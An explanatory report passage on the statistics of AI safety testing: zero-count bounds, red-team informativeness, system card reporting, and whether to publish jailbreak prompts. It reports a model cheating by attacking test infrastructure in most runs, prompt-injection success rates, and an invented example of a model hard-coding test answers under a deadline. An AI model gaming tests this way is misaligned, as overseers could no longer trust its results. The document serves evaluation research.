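Suppose researchers send 520 prompts once each and find no harmful outputs. If the true rate is p and the results are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.57%, so the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, and the result is compatible with about one harmful output in every 174. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 520 prompts, it gives 0.58%.

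The bound doesn't show how well the result separates one possible rate from another. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs at a higher rate p₁ divided by the chance at a lower rate p₀:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

For rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and 520 prompts, this ratio is 0.77 (the inverse of the factor of 1.3 given earlier). A ratio of 1 would be no evidence for either rate. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely beforehand would still give the higher one a probability of about 44%.

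Kaur calls the most that a single result can shift the odds, within a given budget, the evidential ceiling. With a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring possible result is zero, so the ceiling on reassurance depends only on the two rates and the number of prompts. The table shows how many prompts a clean result needs before it favors the lower of two rates by a given factor:

| Rates compared | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
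|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a developer would need odds of 100 to 1 that the model is safe before releasing it. A budget of 100,000 prompts can't reach even 2 to 1 for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

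A small number of harmful outputs can be reassuring even if it isn't zero. A rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 on average, so finding just one favors a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 7 to 1.

All these figures assume that the results are approximately independent. Many test sets violate this assumption because researchers write groups of prompts from the same template. If 520 prompts came from 20 templates, and all the prompts from one template always gave the same result, the test would amount to 20 trials and the upper bound would be 14%. With a milder correlation of 0.1 within templates, the beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered counts, gives a bound of about 1.2%, which is still twice the bound for independent results. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

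Zero counts are even less informative about pressure. If the rate of the behavior is 0.001% on the baseline input and 0.1% on the input under study, the odds ratio is about 100. Yet a test with 520 independent outputs per input would produce no instances of the behavior on either input 59% of the time. Researchers who get two zeros should report the upper bound on each rate and not claim that the input has no effect.

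### Tests that succeed against every model

Red teaming can provide stronger evidence than a fixed set of prompts, but only if it distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. A failed campaign is then (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) times as likely if the model is safe, and a successful one is q₁/q₀ times as likely if it is unsafe:

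| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | A failure favors "safe" by | A success favors "unsafe" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, neither result changes the odds. The ASR against unsafe models is 90% in all three rows, so you can't tell from that figure alone whether a campaign is informative. A test can easily "succeed" against a safe model if the judge accepts harmless text or the requests ask for information that anyone can find.

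According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. After examining the researcher's outputs, the company concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A written success criterion and a log of the model version would have made both points easier to check.

To estimate q₁, testers can run the same campaign on a positive control, a model they know will show the behavior if pushed. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. Both estimates can be wrong if the model under test recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently from the control.

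If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last response, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first.

### How system cards report results

Kaur reviewed nine model reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published between 2023 and 2025. Only one rate of harmful outputs came with its exact numerator and denominator, and none came with the information needed to account for related prompts.

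Even exact counts can be ambiguous. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic found a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts, or 1.2% of prompts (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If a case means a prompt with at least one such response, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is closer to what users experience, but readers can't calculate it from the published counts.

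More recent system cards include more of what a reader needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes the counts of attempts and of scenarios with a success that were needed for the earlier comparison between coding and computer use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 identifies which of the two was tested in each section. They have the same weights but different safeguards, so without that label a reader might mistake the effect of a safeguard for a difference between models.

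Allowing more attempts can greatly increase the measured success rate. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, the rate was 0% "across 200 attempts". If that means 200 independent attempts in total, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate per attempt. If it means 200 attempts in each of many scenarios, the upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios depends on how many scenarios were tested.

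OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for how often the model refuses a fixed set of jailbreaks. Attacker models designed these prompts to work on earlier GPT models, and OpenAI warns that this lowers those models' scores. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which helps test whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. For attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all n attempts as n increases.

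The same card shows how much the size of an improvement depends on the test. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 19. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 4. The tests use different attacks and numbers of attempts, so both figures may be right, but neither is a general measure of the improvement in robustness.

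Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 33.6% that Gray Swan found for Claude Opus 4.5 over ten attempts. Gray Swan drew Astra's attacks from 2026 competitions, after the Opus 4.5 test, and the tested version of Astra had safeguards enabled.

In one OpenAI test, agents facing very hard security problems could cheat by attacking the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary, since the test involved only two planted services. The text gives percentages but not the number of runs, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's true cheating rate.

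Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That finding is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. Anthropic calls the result of a test of influence campaigns inconclusive, because the test seems to have become too easy and uses simulated people. Reporting the result this way seems more useful than a bare pass or fail.

### Publishing the prompts

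Other researchers need the prompts to repeat a measurement exactly. But a published jailbreak may still work, including on other companies' models and on open-weight models, which nobody can update for every user. Publishing the prompts can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

A drawback of keeping a test set private is that readers have to trust the researchers' description of it. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that many of Chu and colleagues' "harmful" requests were harmless, and they could do so only because Chu and colleagues had published the requests.

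Several compromises are in use or under discussion:

- **Publish everything when the content is harmless.** Järviniemi and colleagues released their code and transcripts. Most of the misbehavior they studied was fairly mild, such as suppressing a message in a fictional company.
- **Publish the requests but not the jailbreaks.** Readers can then check whether the requests are harmful and repeat the baseline measurement. They can't reproduce the pressure itself, and some requests may be too sensitive to release.
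- **Let an outside organization run a shared test.** Gray Swan has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This can make results comparable without either company publishing the attacks, provided the attacks and settings match.
- **Keep the test set under controlled access.** Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain prompts that developers can't see in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government program that tests models on hidden data, although it starts with models that process images and text, not with jailbreaks.

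Researchers who withhold their prompts can still publish the baseline input, the number of templates, the success criterion, the judge's error rates and the counts for each prompt under an anonymous label, though none of these fully replaces open replication. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test set, a short code that would change if anyone altered the prompts. An auditor with access to the prompts could later use the hash to confirm that they are the ones used in the original test.

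### An invented specimen report

Everything in this example is invented, including the model, the tasks and the results.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The factor by which a one-hour deadline multiplies the odds that Model A hard-codes a test answer, on one attempt at a coding task from Collection C |
| Behavior | The submitted code returns the expected answer to a visible test without calculating it |
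| Baseline input | The same task, with a sentence of similar length about the next team meeting in place of the deadline |
| Model and settings | Model A, version of October 1, 2026; temperature 1; medium reasoning effort; no tools or external filters; system prompt: "You are a coding assistant." |
| Sample | 150 tasks, five wordings of each input, and two outputs per task and wording, for 1,500 outputs per input |
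| Attempts and stopping rule | Each output is one attempt. The team fixed the sample size in advance and did not extend it. Nine requests failed because of server errors, and the team sent each of them again. |
| Choice of inputs | The team drew the tasks at random from the 900 in Collection C. Two people wrote all the wordings before seeing any outputs, and the team dropped none. |
| Judge | A language model with a written rule. Two people who didn't know which input the model had received labeled a separate set of Model A's outputs. The judge caught 47 of 50 real cases for the baseline and 48 of 50 for the deadline, and wrongly flagged 2 of 200 other outputs for each. |
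| Absolute rates | Baseline: 60 of 1,500, or 4.0% (95% interval 2.0% to 6.0%). Deadline: 150 of 1,500, or 10.0% (6.6% to 13.4%). |
| Pressure | Odds ratio 2.7 (1.6 to 4.4); difference 6.0 percentage points (2.8 to 9.2) |
| Intervals | The team resampled whole tasks. Treating all 3,000 outputs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval for the difference, 4.2 to 7.8 points. |
| Correction for judge errors | With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the corrected rates are 3.2% and 9.6%, and the odds ratio is 3.2. The correction is uncertain because it depends on only four false positives. |
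| Variation | Rates for the five deadline wordings ranged from 7.0% to 13.3%. On 96 of the 150 tasks, the model never hard-coded an answer with either input. |
| Limits | The result applies to Model A at these settings, on tasks like those in Collection C. The intervals don't cover new wordings. The study doesn't estimate how often users set such deadlines, so it can't forecast how often hard-coding occurs in deployment. |
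| Materials | The team has published all tasks, prompts, outputs, verdicts and analysis code, since none of them would help anyone cause serious harm. |
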